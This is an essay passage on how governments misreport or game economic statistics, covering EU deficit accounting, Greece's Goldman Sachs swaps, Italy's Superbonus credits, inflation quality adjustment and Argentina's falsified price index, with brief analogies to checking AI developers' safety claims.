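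A gap between lights and GDP does not always mean that someone has exaggerated. *Dynamics and Spatial Distribution of Global Nighttime Lights* (2013) reports that official figures for Burundi showed the economy shrinking by 0.3% a year between 1992 and 2006, while lights implied growth of 2.9% a year. A government trying to impress its voters would not understate growth, so the likelier explanation is poor data, faulty estimates from lights, or both.

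Democracies may also exaggerate their growth. Chan, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, and several colleagues used night-time lights to look for this. They found that overstating growth by about 1% was associated with a 0.5% rise in the share of voters who intended to support the government. If democracies do exaggerate, Martinez's comparison measures only how much more autocracies exaggerate than democracies.

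*Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) applies the method to cities. One of its measures subtracts a city's rank by reported GDP from its rank by brightness. A city that ranks 40th in brightness and 25th in GDP scores 15, which the study treats as a sign of over-reporting. Scores were lower where articles with specific economic data circulated on social media. But a city full of well-paid office workers could get a high score even if its reported GDP were accurate.

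The lights test is therefore good at finding a pattern across many countries, but it is much weaker evidence against any one of them. It also cannot distinguish falsified data from a flattering choice of method, since both raise reported GDP without adding light. To tell them apart, someone has to see the sources and calculations, as Eurostat's experts did in Athens.

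## Government deficits: classifying spending under a penalty

A common standard for government deficits has a better chance of working in the European Union than almost anywhere else. The member states are fairly similar, EU law binds them to one set of accounting rules, and Eurostat explains those rules in a detailed manual and checks the results. But the EU limits the size of deficits, and governments have sometimes met the limit by recording money differently instead of borrowing less.

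### Why a limit tempts governments

The EU limits a government's yearly deficit to 3% of GDP and its debt to 60%. The debt figure includes bonds, loans and deposits at face value but excludes pension promises and unpaid bills. A country above 60% can still comply if its debt is falling fast enough. A country with a deficit above 3% can be fined only at the end of the excessive deficit procedure, after the other member states have told it to correct its budget.

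Eleven of the 27 EU members ran deficits above 3% of GDP in 2025 (Rosu, *11 Of 27 EU Member Countries Posted Over 3% Of GDP Deficits*, 2026), and twelve had debts above 60% of GDP (Statement, *Most EU Countries Breach Deficit and Debt Rules*, 2026). The European Commission (2026) listed ten countries in the excessive deficit procedure, including Italy. Italy's deficit was 70 billion euros, or 3.1% of GDP (The Peninsula, *Italy's public deficit falls but still above EU ceiling*, 2026). That was roughly 2 billion euros over the limit, so classifying one large item differently could have brought Italy within it.

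A government that expects to exceed the deficit limit has three choices, as Alt, Lassen and Wehner (2014) explain in *It Isn't Just about Greece*. It can cut spending or raise taxes, which voters dislike. It can exceed the limit openly and face the penalty. Or it can leave the budget unchanged and record it so that the deficit looks smaller, which draws no objection until someone notices. In *What do deficits tell us about debt?*, von Hagen and Wolff (2006) use a model of this choice by the economist Gian Maria Milesi-Ferretti. It predicts more creative accounting when governments have little to fear from detection and when obeying the rule would hurt most, as in a recession.

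Detailed definitions reduce a government's discretion but don't remove the temptation to game them. Two transactions can have almost the same effect on public finances and still be classified differently, so a finance ministry that knows the manual well can design a deal to get the more favourable classification.

### Ways to move an item out of the deficit

One way to lower a reported deficit is to place spending in a body that does not count as part of government. The EU's deficit measure covers central, regional and local government and social security funds. It leaves out state-owned companies that earn enough from sales, so their losses and debts do not appear in it.

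In 1990, a few months before reunification, East Germany put its state-owned companies into a holding company called the Treuhandanstalt. In 1995 the German federal government took over the holding company's debts of 204 billion marks, and German public debt rose by more than 6% of GDP on top of the deficit. The German statistical office wanted to count the debts in the deficit too. As von Hagen and Wolff recount, the finance minister, Theo Waigel, objected, and Eurostat accepted his view.

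Statisticians can also change later which bodies count as government. Germany's debt rose from 74.4% of GDP in 2009 to 83.2% in 2010. Alves, Mendes and Silva Leal (2026), in *Stock-Flow Adjustments and Fiscal Sustainability in the European Union*, attribute the rise to a reclassification. The bodies winding down the bad assets of two banks, Hypo Real Estate and WestLB, had begun to count as part of government.

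Governments can also misreport the timing of spending. EU rules require them to record most spending when the obligation arises, regardless of when they pay. If the military receives a ship in December and pays for it in March, the cost counts toward the year of delivery. A ministry that fails to record the delivery makes that year's deficit look smaller, as Greece did with military equipment for several years.

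A government can also lower its reported deficit by relabelling a payment. If it pays a state railway to cover yearly losses, the payment counts as spending and adds to the deficit. If it buys new shares in the railway and can expect a market return, it has exchanged one asset for another, and the deficit does not change. In 2002 Eurostat challenged Portugal for recording 7.4 billion euros of subsidies to seven public enterprises, including the Lisbon metro, as share purchases. Portugal refused to provide information about them. Von Hagen and Wolff note that it is very hard in practice to check whether governments have labelled such payments correctly.

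Governments also have to classify the money they receive, which can be revenue or a form of borrowing. In 1997, France Télécom made a large one-off payment to the French state, which in return took over the future pensions of the company's civil servants. That year's figures determined which countries could adopt the euro first, and France was allowed to count the payment as revenue without counting the promised pensions as debt.

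Suppose a state receives 5 billion euros in such a deal and takes on pensions that will cost 5 billion in today's money. It is no richer, but its deficit is 5 billion lower this year and slightly higher in each year that it pays the pensions. A loan would have affected its finances in much the same way without lowering the deficit. Alt and colleagues cite an estimate by Dafflon and Rossi that accounting devices lowered France's 1997 deficit by about three quarters of a percent of GDP, a quarter of the permitted maximum.

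Such devices were common. Koen and van den Noord counted 206 one-off transactions, creative accounting operations and classification errors in 15 EU countries between 1993 and 2003. About a quarter were in Greece and a sixth in Italy. The count includes legitimate measures, such as tax amnesties, as well as manipulation, so it doesn't show how often governments broke the rules.

### The Greek currency swaps

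Greece had borrowed in dollars and yen as well as in its own currency. Under EU rules, governments converted foreign-currency debt into euros at the year-end exchange rate, so the rise of the dollar and the yen in 1999 and 2000 made Greek debt look larger. Governments often protect themselves against exchange-rate changes with a currency swap, a contract to exchange payments in one currency for payments in another.

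Greece's swaps with Goldman Sachs in December 2000 and June 2001 were unusual because they used an old exchange rate. If Greece owed 1 billion dollars when a dollar was worth 1.10 euros, a swap at that rate would fix the debt at 1.1 billion euros. At an older rate of 0.95, the same debt would appear as 950 million euros. The bank would have no reason to give away the 150 million euro difference, so it would have to recover it some other way.

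Goldman Sachs confirms that it lost value on the currency swaps and that a long-term interest rate swap with Greece made up for the loss. In effect, Greece had borrowed the difference and would repay it through the interest rate swap. The currency swaps cut Greece's recorded debt by 2.367 billion euros, from 105.3% to 103.7% of GDP. The EU had already approved Greece's entry to the euro in June 2000, so the swaps could not have secured it, although people sometimes say they did. They left Greece's debt far above the 60% limit but helped the country show that its debt was falling.

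The bank and the Greek government maintained that the swaps followed Eurostat's principles at the time. If so, this was gaming within the rules rather than misreporting. Eurostat changed its rules in 2008 so that such swaps would show up in the national debt, according to *Greek woes focus attention on role of Eurostat*.

Accounts differ on when Eurostat learned of the swaps. Eurostat says it learned of them only in early 2010 and did not settle how to treat them until September of that year. But Central Banking's *Eurostat continues to deny knowledge of Greece-Goldman swaps* cites a 2003 article about the transaction in the magazine Risk and a Goldman official's testimony that Eurostat was told. The Risk article shows only that Eurostat could have known. The official's testimony is more direct, but it comes from the bank that arranged the swaps.

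### Italy's renovation tax credits

Accounting choices can change a deficit by much larger amounts even when nobody hides anything. In 2020 Italy introduced the "Superbonus", a tax credit worth 110% of the cost of making homes more energy-efficient or safer in earthquakes. An owner who spent 100,000 euros could take 110,000 off their income tax over five years. They could instead sell the credit to a builder or a bank, which would use it to pay its own taxes.

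EU rules distinguish two kinds of tax credit. If people lose whatever exceeds their tax bill, the credit is "non-payable" and reduces government revenue in the years when they use it. If the government will bear the full cost in any case, the credit is "payable" and counts as spending when people earn it. The 110,000 euros would therefore add the same total to the deficit under either classification, as 22,000 in each of five years or 110,000 in the first.

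Italy's statistical office, Istat, initially treated the Superbonus as a non-payable tax credit. Eurostat's *Statistical recording of Superbonus 110%, Transition 4.0 and other renovation tax credits* (2023) recounts that Eurostat had doubts as early as January 2021, because owners could sell credits they could not use, so little of the credit would be lost. But Eurostat called this a borderline case and provisionally accepted Istat's treatment until it revised its manual. The new edition, published in February 2023, treats freely transferable credits as payable unless people are likely to lose a noticeable amount of them. Istat then proposed to reclassify the Superbonus as payable, and Eurostat agreed.

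After the reclassification, Italy's reported deficit rose from 7.2% to 9.0% of GDP for 2021, or by about 32 billion euros, and from 9.5% to 9.7% for 2020. The 2022 deficit was 8.0%, compared with a government target of 5.6%. Kitco's *Italy posts firm growth in 2022, but budget deficit overshoots* (2023) reports these figures, along with debt of 144.7% of GDP at the end of 2022, slightly lower than planned. The reclassification did not add to debt because the government loses the cash only when someone uses a credit.

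The change also led the government to sharply curtail the scheme in February 2023, Kitco (2023) reported, because new credits would now count in full in that year's deficit. The scheme had cost taxpayers about the same under the old treatment, but most of the cost had counted in later years' deficits.

The reclassification also helped Italy later. The EU had relaxed its budget rules during the pandemic and did not fully apply them again until 2024, so the extra deficits fell in years when they did Italy little harm. Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian business newspaper, reported that Italians used 44.2 billion euros of old credits in 2025, which increased debt but not the deficit, while newly earned credits added 5.3 billion to the deficit. Under the original treatment, Italy's 2025 deficit would have been close to 5% of GDP instead of 3.1%. There is no sign that Istat made the change for this reason,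 and Eurostat had raised the question two years before.

Even the new treatment depended on a forecast of how many credits would go unused. Eurostat warned in *Statistical recording of Superbonus according to new legislation adopted in 2023* (2023) that it might have to reverse the classification back to 2020 if that share was more than negligible. Banks had at times stopped buying the credits because they had no more taxes to offset. The correct deficit for 2021 therefore depended partly on what banks would do years later. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that Eurostat eventually kept the credits for 2020–2023 as payable and classified most of those earned after a reform in 2024 as non-payable.

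### The gap between debt and the deficit

A government that keeps spending out of its deficit usually still has to borrow the money. Its debt then grows by more than the deficit can explain, which gives outsiders something to check:

change in debt = deficit + stock-flow adjustment

The stock-flow adjustment is the change in a government's debt minus its reported deficit. If debt rises by 15 billion euros in a year with a reported deficit of 6 billion, the adjustment is 15 − 6 = 9 billion, and someone should be able to explain it.

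Perhaps the government borrowed 5 billion to build up a pension reserve, and a stronger dollar added 1 billion to the value of its foreign debt. Both are innocent explanations. The remaining 3 billion went to a state railway that loses money every year, but the government recorded it as a purchase of shares. This payment is a subsidy, so the deficit should be 9 billion. In an economy of 250 billion, that is 3.6% of GDP instead of 2.4%, well above the limit.

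Some innocent gaps disappear with time. If a government sells a bond for 90 million euros and must repay 110 million, its debt rises by 110 million at once because EU rules count debt at face value. The extra 20 million is interest, which enters the deficit gradually until the bond falls due. Other gaps last for decades. Finland saves for public pensions by buying financial assets, which creates a gap that Alves and colleagues put at about 0.9% of GDP a year.

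Italy's tax credits also explain most of the gap between its 2025 deficit and the rise in its debt. Startmag's *How are Italy's public finances doing?* reports that the debt rose from 2,967 billion euros in 2024 to 3,096 billion in 2025. That increase of 129 billion exceeded the deficit of 70 billion by 59 billion, and the old credits account for 44.2 billion of the difference. Italy had already included those credits in earlier deficits, so this part of the gap is not a result of gaming.

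The check does not catch everything. France Télécom's payment left no gap, because the cash reduced France's need to borrow by as much as it reduced the deficit. The Greek swaps lowered debt without changing the deficit, so they made the adjustment smaller. *From Deficits to Debt and Back* (Buti, Nogueira Martins and Turrini) models adjustments that make the deficit look smaller separately from those that make the debt look smaller. A government that used both in the same year could end up with no visible gap.

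### Did the rules cause the gap?

Von Hagen and Wolff examined the 15 countries that were EU members before 2004, using data from 1980 to 2003. They first compared each country's debt in 2003 with its initial debt plus all its deficits since. Greek debt was 43 percentage points of GDP higher than this sum, German debt 15 points and Finnish debt 64. Finland had the largest gap, but it had used budget surpluses to buy assets, so a large gap is not in itself evidence of manipulation.

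The paper therefore tests whether the gap and the deficit moved together. If gaps arise from exchange rates and accidents of timing, they should be unrelated to the deficit. If governments shift spending out of the deficit, a larger gap should go with a smaller deficit. Between 1980 and 1997, the correlation was −0.03, practically zero. From 1998, when the Stability and Growth Pact made the deficit limit binding, it was −0.53.

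Their main regression, leaving out some controls, is:

change in debt = *a* + *b* · gap + *c* · T + *d* · T · gap

Debt, the deficit and the gap are measured as shares of GDP, and T is 1 from 1998 and 0 before. If the gap and the deficit are unrelated, one more point of gap adds one point of debt, so *b* is 1. A negative *d* means that after 1998 the deficit tended to be smaller when the gap was larger. The estimates were 0.91 for *b* and −0.25 for *d*, so under the pact each extra point of gap went with a deficit a quarter of a point lower. The result held without Finland and Sweden, without the countries outside the euro, and without Germany and France.

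The link was strongest where the limit constrained governments. When von Hagen and Wolff excluded years with a budget surplus, they found the link only in countries whose debt was growing by more than 3% of GDP a year, with a coefficient of −0.62. This is good evidence that the limit influenced how governments kept their accounts, but weaker evidence of intent in any single case, because an honest mistake that understates the deficit overstates the gap by the same amount.

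Alves and colleagues have challenged much of the research on these gaps. They show that some common ways of calculating the gap leave the deficit inside it, so large gaps and large deficits appear correlated even when they are unrelated. With correct figures for all 27 current members from 1995 to 2024, the correlation between the gap and the budget balance shrinks from −0.77 to −0.13. Von Hagen and Wolff calculated the gap correctly and found that large gaps went with small deficits, so this criticism does not refute their work. But their pattern does not appear in the longer record for the whole EU either. It probably describes the pact's early years and the governments closest to the limit.

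Alt and colleagues asked which governments were most likely to use the gap. They studied 14 EU countries between 1990 and 2007 and rated each one's budget transparency, including independent audits and budget forecasts for later years. In the least transparent countries, the gap grew as elections approached. It grew by about 1% of GDP with each year closer to an election at Greece's level of transparency, and by about 0.5% at the level of Italy and Portugal. In the most transparent countries, elections made no clear difference.

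The pact itself widened the gap by about four percentage points of GDP at Greece's level of transparency, but had no significant effect in more transparent countries. Leaving Greece out of the data gave similar estimates. The election effect appeared in particular accounts, mainly as subsidies recorded as share purchases and, to a lesser extent, as deliveries recorded too late. At Portugal's level of transparency, these two devices together amounted to about 0.6% of GDP, a fifth of the permitted deficit. This strengthens the case for manipulation, although Eurostat published the necessary accounts for only six countries.

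Transparency may not be the whole explanation. Alt and colleagues gave each country one fixed transparency score, so they cannot fully separate its effect from that of other lasting differences, such as the quality of the civil service. Still, they have good reason to doubt that stricter limits will help if outsiders cannot see how governments arrive at their figures. If the same is true of AI, a shared safety threshold will work worst where developers disclose least about their tests.

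Since 2024, EU rules have set each country a spending ceiling covering at least four years, which the European Commission derives from a forecast of the country's debt. The Commission assumes that the stock-flow adjustment will be zero after the first two years for every country except Finland, Greece and Luxembourg. Any other government whose debt keeps growing faster than its deficits explain will therefore get a looser ceiling than an accurate forecast would give it.

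## Inflation: a common index with national methods

The EU also uses inflation to decide which countries can adopt the euro, but its members started out with price indices that were not comparable. Eurostat's *Harmonised Index of Consumer Prices (HICP) Methodological Manual* (2024) describes how attempts to harmonize them in the 1970s and 1980s failed because countries were unwilling or unable to change an important national figure just to ease international comparison. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which set the conditions for joining the euro, made comparison essential. Even then, a committee of European statisticians rejected a plan to impose uniform rules on the national indices, some of which had legal protection.

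The committee settled on a second index, the Harmonised Index of Consumer Prices (HICP), which first appeared in 1997. Countries could keep their own index for national purposes, such as adjusting pensions. Ireland's statisticians took a similar approach years later, when they began to publish GNI* alongside GDP.

### From basket to index

The HICP's basket covers only what households buy with money, so it leaves out food that a farming family grows for itself. Statisticians take the weights of the product groups mainly from the national accounts and update them every year. The sample must include any product that accounts for at least 0.1% of spending.

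They then track the prices of particular products in particular shops each month, using price collectors, checkout records (scanner data) or software that copies prices from websites. The products should stay the same, because otherwise the index would reflect changes in what shops sell as well as inflation.

When a product disappears, EU rules generally let an office estimate the missing price for two months, after which it must pick a replacement. The new product should be similar to the old one but also popular enough to represent what people now buy. The office may not select it for its similar price, since that could hide price increases that manufacturers introduce with new models.

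If the new product is better or worse than the old one, the office has to adjust for quality. Eurostat gives the example of a car that costs 30,000 euros one month and 30,500 the next, but now comes with satellite navigation. Two honest statisticians could disagree about how much the navigation is worth. If the office values it at 500 euros, it records no price change; at 200 euros, it records an increase of 300 euros, or 1%.

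### What the rules leave open

EU law fixes the classification of products, the yearly update of the weights and the general formula for combining them. It leaves data sources and sampling methods to each country because the best choice depends on local circumstances. Employ America, a research group, pointed out in 2022 that the rules become less prescriptive closer to the level of individual prices.

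National offices even have some choice in how they average prices. Suppose an office tracks two jars of jam, one at 2 euros and one at 8, and only the cheaper one goes up, to 3 euros. The average price rises from 5 to 5.50 euros, or 10%. If the office instead uses the geometric mean of the two price changes, which gives both jars equal importance, jam goes up by about 22%. EU rules allow both methods, though their results are usually much closer in a large sample.

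The EU limits this freedom by setting a standard for the result. Two countries that applied their methods to the same prices and weights should get the same inflation rate, with a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points in the average annual change. In DeRock and Mügge's terms, this mostly harmonizes products, and it gives up some of what *The statistical trilemma* calls prescriptiveness to fit local conditions. National offices normally have to send Eurostat only the indices and weights for groups of goods and services. Eurostat reviews their methods and visits them, but without the individual prices it cannot routinely recalculate one country's index with another country's method.

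### Leaving out the homes people own

The largest gap in the HICP is the cost of living in a home one owns. When statisticians prepared the index in the mid-1990s, some national indices ignored this cost, some estimated the rent that owners would pay for a similar home, and the rest counted mortgage interest. The statisticians did not have enough time to agree on a comparable measure, so they left the cost out. They also excluded health and education at first, but added many of those costs in 2000 and 2001.

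Homeowners' housing costs have stayed out of the HICP because every way of measuring them conflicts with some principle of the index. GDP includes an estimated rent for homeowners, but nobody pays that rent, and the HICP covers only payments. Mortgage interest is a payment, but national accountants do not treat it as consumption. The purchase price of a home is also a payment, but it covers an investment as well as consumption. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/792 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) therefore provides for a separate index of owners' housing costs. The European Central Bank lists adding this index to the HICP as a priority for the coming years but expects it to take time.

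The exclusion makes national figures easier to compare but less relevant, especially in countries where most people own their homes, because the index leaves out much of the cost of housing there. If a family's mortgage payments double, the HICP does not change. Rents have a larger weight in countries with many tenants, such as Germany. The index also excluded gambling, at least until 2023, because countries had not agreed on a common method for measuring its price.

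### The price of a better laptop

Suppose a laptop costs 1,000 euros and its replacement costs the same but is 10% better. A statistical office that compares the two prices directly records no change. An office that adjusts for quality counts the new laptop as 1.1 old ones, which puts the price of one old laptop at 1,000 / 1.1 = 909 euros, a fall of 9.1%. If every laptop in the sample is replaced this way and laptops make up 2% of the basket, the choice of method alone changes the inflation rate by 0.02 × 9.1 = 0.18 percentage points, almost twice the EU's tolerance.

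A gap of this size can matter to a country that wants to join the euro. Its average inflation over a year can be at most 1.5 percentage points above that of the three EU members with the best record on price stability. In 2006 the EU turned down Lithuania, whose inflation rate of 2.7% was just above that year's limit of 2.6%. A different way of adjusting for quality could have brought Lithuania under the limit, so the narrow miss suggests that its statisticians did not look for a more convenient method.

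The limit also depends on other countries' methods. If one of the three best performers switched to a method that lowered its inflation rate by 0.18 points, their average and the limit would both fall by 0.06 points. A candidate could then fail because another country's statistical office changed its method for laptops.

### How much national methods differ

In a test by Keating and Murtagh on laptops and desktops, two common methods of adjusting prices for quality produced indices more than 8 points apart after five months (cited in Conflitti, Goldhammer and colleagues, 2022, *Is There a Measurement Bias from Quality Adjustment in Austria and Italy?*). Hedonic regression uses the prices of many models to estimate what buyers pay for each feature, such as memory or processor speed. Bridged overlap assumes that the price of a replacement changed by as much as the prices of products that stayed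 on the market, and attributes the rest of the price difference between the old and new products to quality. Ireland switched from bridged overlap to hedonic regression for personal computers in September 2019 (CSO, *Methodology change for Computers and Printers*).

Bridged overlap can also go wrong with simpler goods. Suppose a teapot launches at 40 euros, drops to 30 in a clearance sale and is then replaced by an equally good one at 40. The index records the 25% fall, but the method treats most of the rise back to 40 euros as an improvement in quality. After several such cycles, teapots appear to have become much cheaper. Ireland's CSO used bridged overlap for 60% of replacements among goods of this kind in December 2025, and has since changed its method because of this bias.

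Conflitti and colleagues compare Austria and Italy. Austrian statisticians often estimate what share of a price difference reflects quality, choosing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. If a new washing machine costs 100 euros more than the old one and they choose 25%, they record a price increase of 75 euros. Italian statisticians mostly compare prices directly or use bridged overlap.

To check the Austrian and Italian indices, the researchers took the individual prices of selected goods from 2011 to 2018 and recalculated the indices twice, once assuming that quality explains the whole price difference and once assuming that it explains none of it. An official index should normally lie between the two results. Most did, and the study found no systematic bias. *HICP*, a later version by Conflitti and her co-authors, reports that Austrian indices generally lie well within this range while Italian ones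 tend to be near the bottom, possibly because Italy adjusts too much for some products.

This is a weak test, because two countries can both pass it and still report quite different inflation rates. It also fails for products like the laptop that improves at an unchanged price. Both extreme assumptions then give a price change of zero, so the 9.1% fall would count as an error even if the new laptop was 10% better. Conflitti and colleagues acknowledge that an improvement can be worth more than the difference in price.

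*Same phone, different price* (Menz, Wieland and Beck, 2025) reports that official mobile phone prices rose by 2% in Portugal and fell by 60% in Estonia between January 2016 and September 2021, although phones are much the same everywhere and easy to trade. The researchers applied one method of quality adjustment to scanner data for 15 groups of products, mostly electronics, from Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands. The range of inflation rates for these products shrank from about 10 percentage points to about 4.

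The products make up only 1.5% of the HICP, so the effect on the range of overall inflation rates is about 0.1 points. Menz and colleagues estimate that it would be 0.5 points if the same held for other goods that need quality adjustment, such as cars and medicines. Even the 0.1-point figure may overstate the effect of quality adjustment, because the researchers replaced the official price data as well as the official methods. Still, if a few electronic goods can produce a gap about as large as the EU's whole tolerance, the HICP probably does not meet its own standard of comparability.

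Outsiders struggle to check this because offices rarely publish the effect of their adjustments. Menz, Wieland and Beck, in *Estimating the Impact of Quality Adjustment on Consumer Price Inflation*, know of only one office that publishes it regularly, Sweden's. It adjusts about 27% of the products in its basket, which lowers inflation by 0.3 percentage points. In 2020 the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, noted that the prices of quality-adjusted goods had risen more slowly in Sweden than in most of western Europe, although a weaker krona should have made imports more expensive. Its economists suspected that differences in method were large enough to affect the whole index. None of these researchers accuses an office of choosing a method to please its government.

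### Argentina's false figures

In Argentina, the government did interfere. Inflation rose above 12% in 2006 and became a political problem, which subsidies and price controls failed to solve. *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021) reports that the government also tried to find out which shops the statistical office, INDEC, used for its sample. Officials who knew the shops could have pressed them to hold down the prices used in the index. In January 2007 the government took direct control of INDEC and fired the people responsible for the price index. Official inflation stayed below 9.7% that year, while people surveyed in December expected 30%.

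Alberto Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, tested the official inflation figures against prices from supermarket websites. From October 2007 to March 2011, his software recorded the daily price of everything sold on the website of a large supermarket in each of five Latin American countries, about 20,000 products per shop. He averaged the price changes within each category and, except in Venezuela, combined the categories using the official weights. He then compared the result with official inflation for the same kinds of goods (food, drinks and household products).

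Results from the other four countries showed that the method worked. In Chile, average yearly inflation was 3.00% online and 3.19% in the official figures. In Venezuela, where prices were rising much faster, it was 27.4% online and 29.4% officially. In Argentina, however, the online rate was 20.1% and the official rate was 8.4%. Over the whole period, online prices there more than doubled while the official index rose by 35%.

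Cavallo found no innocent explanation for the gap. Inflation was also far above the official rate at a small online supermarket for wealthier customers, and among 597 products that had at some point been under price controls. He rebuilt INDEC's basket of basic foods from its published contents, and its price rose by 91%, compared with 31% in the official version. When striking farmers blocked roads in March 2008, food prices jumped online but hardly moved in the official basket. Quality adjustment could not explain the difference either, because statistical offices rarely use it for these goods.

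An index that counted only a third of online inflation followed the official one closely. Cavallo took this as a sign that officials were changing the totals at the end of the calculation, a step only a handful of people see, instead of altering thousands of individual prices. This is plausible, but there is much stronger evidence that the figures were false than of how officials falsified them. If he is right, a more prescriptive standard would not have helped, because officials could have changed the totals under any method.

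The false index also distorted other statistics, such as the poverty rate. Argentina's official rate was 9.9% in early 2011, but Cavallo estimated 25.9% using food prices from the online index.

He could make these estimates because supermarket prices were public and INDEC had published its weights and methods before the takeover. In 2011 the government fined economists who published their own inflation estimates and threatened them with prison, and most stopped. But the government could not stop software from collecting prices from public websites. Nobody could have checked Greece's currency swaps this way, because a government's contracts with its bank are usually not public. Outsiders can check closed AI models only in part, because they can freely test only the public version.

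This kind of outside check is too rough to settle smaller disputes. The online index covered less than half of Argentina's basket by weight, left out rents and most services, and relied on shops in one city. Even in Chile, where the online and official rates matched best, they differed by 0.19 points, about as much as the results from the two ways of treating the laptop.

Argentina had announced in 2010 that it would develop a new index with the IMF, but Cavallo thought this was mainly a way to avoid sanctions. In February 2013 the IMF censured the country for failing to correct its inflation and GDP figures, the first time it had censured a member over its data. Argentina kept publishing false figures until a new government took office in December 2015. The new government suspended the index, reorganized INDEC and started publishing a new index in June 2016. The IMF lifted the censure that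 November. Inflacion Verdadera, the website Cavallo had set up to publish his own index, stopped covering Argentina in February 2018.

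## How false deficit figures were caught, and what followed

When Greece misreported its deficit, Eurostat had to work from the figures that Greek officials sent. It had nothing to compare them with, whereas Cavallo had public prices in Argentina. Eurostat found false figures in 2004 but did not get reliable ones until November 2010.

Twice a year, EU members send Eurostat tables of their deficit and debt for the past four years. Eurostat has about three weeks to compare the tables with other accounts and ask questions. If it still has doubts, it can correct the figures itself or publish them with a reservation, a public warning about their quality. Revised tables alone are no sign of wrongdoing. The European Commission's *On the quality of fiscal data reported by Member States in 2010* (2011) counted 29 revised submissions from 18 countries in October 2010, and most of the revisions fixed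 minor errors.

### The 2004 review

In March 2004 Greece reported a deficit of 1.7% of GDP for 2003, and Eurostat attached a reservation to the figure. A new Greek government then ordered an audit of the public finances, and by September the figure had risen to 4.6%. The deficits for 2000 to 2002, which Greece had reported as 2.0%, 1.4% and 1.4%, rose to 4.1%, 3.7% and 3.7%. The revised deficits exceeded the 3% limit in all four years.

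Eurostat's *Revision of the Greek Government Deficit and Debt Figures* (2004) attributes almost 90% of the revisions to military spending, social security and taxes. For 2000, missing military spending accounted for 1.9 percentage points of the 2.1-point revision. Greek officials had told Eurostat that they had full information on arms deliveries, but the deliveries were confidential and only a small part reached the accounts. They had also overstated the surplus of the social security funds, using an old survey, and counted taxes that the state was unlikely to collect.

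Another clue came from the IMF, whose figures for debts the Greek government had taken over from other bodies were larger than those Greece had given Eurostat. Greek officials attributed the gap partly to a different definition of the public sector.

Eurostat also revised the figures for the years before Greece joined the euro, raising the 1999 deficit from 1.8% to 3.4% of GDP. That was the last full year before the EU approved Greece's entry, and the correction came more than four years after the approval.

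### Five reservations

After the review, Greece raised its reported deficit for 2003 another five times, to 6.2% of GDP by April 2007. The figure fell to 5.6% that October, when the larger GDP figure came into use.

Between 2005 and 2009, Eurostat issued five reservations about Greek data, far more than for any other country. The European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) gives the reasons, which included the recording of EU grants, doubtful social security accounts and surveys that covered too few public bodies. Even when Eurostat published Greek figures without a reservation, it often had to correct them first.

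One of these checks worked well. In April 2008 Greece reported a deficit of 2.8% of GDP for 2007, but two sets of accounts that should have matched differed by 0.6% of GDP. Eurostat sent inspectors in June and September, and the reported deficit for 2007 rose to 3.5%, above the limit.

The European Commission's *Methodological issues* (2010) explains part of the mismatch. The Greek treasury had an account at the central bank with many sub-accounts. One set of accounts included all the money in these sub-accounts, but the deficit calculation left out many of the payments into and out of them. The finance ministry could not say exactly what each sub-account was for. The check had shown that something was missing, but Eurostat could not tell how much of it belonged in the deficit, so it suggested counting half of the remaining balances until someone had examined them.

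In April 2009 Greece reported a deficit of 4.8% for 2008. Eurostat questioned the social security surplus, and the deficit figure rose to 5.0%. Eurostat also asked about unpaid hospital bills, and the Greek authorities sent official health ministry documents certifying the amounts. Eurostat then approved the figures. The European Commission later conceded that, with hindsight, the approval did not appear appropriate.

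### Two sets of figures in October 2009

On 2 October 2009 Greece raised its reported 2008 deficit to 5.6%. Two days later the opposition won the national election. Greece then left Eurostat's questions unanswered for nine days. On 21 October, the afternoon before Eurostat was due to publish, Greece sent new tables that put the 2008 deficit at 7.7% and raised the 2009 forecast from 3.7% to 12.5%. Eurostat published the 2008 figure with a reservation.

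That week the head of the Greek statistical service contacted Eurostat several times to complain about political interference. He said the finance ministry's accounting office had first given him figures that implied a deficit of 6.7%. He was then told to wait until the office had met the minister, and finally to send the higher figures despite his objections.

Inspectors went to Athens in November, and the European Commission published its findings in January 2010. It sorted the errors by cause and classed several as deliberate misreporting:

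- The accounting office had calculated 495 million euros of interest correctly in March but reported only 45 million.
- The same office counted 300 million euros from closed government accounts as revenue, although the money had only moved from one part of government to another.
- Hospitals had reported about 3.3 billion euros of unpaid bills for 2005–2008 in a survey, but the statistical service recorded only 2.3 billion.

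Other errors looked unintentional. The statistical service had overestimated taxes by 650 million euros because it had no data for January and February, which count towards the previous year, and relied on optimistic forecasts.

The new government also interfered. The finance ministry told the statisticians to add another 2.5 billion euros of hospital debts to the 2008 deficit. Nobody knew the true total, and there was no reason to put the whole amount in one year. The statistical service objected, and the European Commission called the decision wrong. This item made up half of the increase in the reported deficit between 2 and 21 October. An incoming government can benefit from reporting a large deficit under its predecessor, so a higher figure is not necessarily more honest.

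The inspectors also found that officials had exchanged some figures by phone and left others without written documentation, and that it was often unclear who was responsible for a number. The accounting office had known since April that it needed to correct the 300 million euros, but its managers never told the statistical service. Eurostat could not have discovered this by checking the tables at its offices in Luxembourg, because the tables contained only totals.

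### What Eurostat was not allowed to see

After the 2004 scandal, the European Commission asked for the power to inspect every member state regularly and to oblige governments to hand over whatever information it needed to judge their data. The member states agreed to much less in 2005. Inspections remained exceptional and could not go beyond "the purely statistical domain", and governments had no general duty to provide information. Eurostat was to deal with the officials who compiled the deficit, even if the false entries came from somewhere else.

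This resistance was based on subsidiarity, the principle that the EU leaves to member states what they can do well enough themselves. The European Commission describes a balance between its supervision and each country's freedom to organize its own statistics. Governments also had an obvious interest in keeping inspectors away from their books, though this does not prove that it was their motive. In 2005 the finance ministers took up the independence of Eurostat itself, which led to an outside board to monitor both Eurostat and the national offices.

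The rules assumed good faith and made no provision for fraud. Greece was the only country to receive the special inspections, and it had made most of the improvements Eurostat had requested. But those improvements concerned methods, and the European Commission concluded that even full compliance would not have prevented deliberate misreporting in 2009. The Commission had an incentive to blame its weak powers, since Eurostat had approved the false figures, but it also admitted that the powers it had asked for would only have reduced the risk of misreporting.

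### How the 2009 deficit reached 15.4%

In April 2010 Eurostat put the Greek deficit for 2009 at 13.6% of GDP, above the government's earlier estimate of 12.7%. An EU official told MNI (2010), a financial news agency, that the Goldman Sachs swaps were not yet in the figures. Eurostat attached a reservation to its figure and expected its investigations to add 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points to the deficit, but they added 1.8 points.

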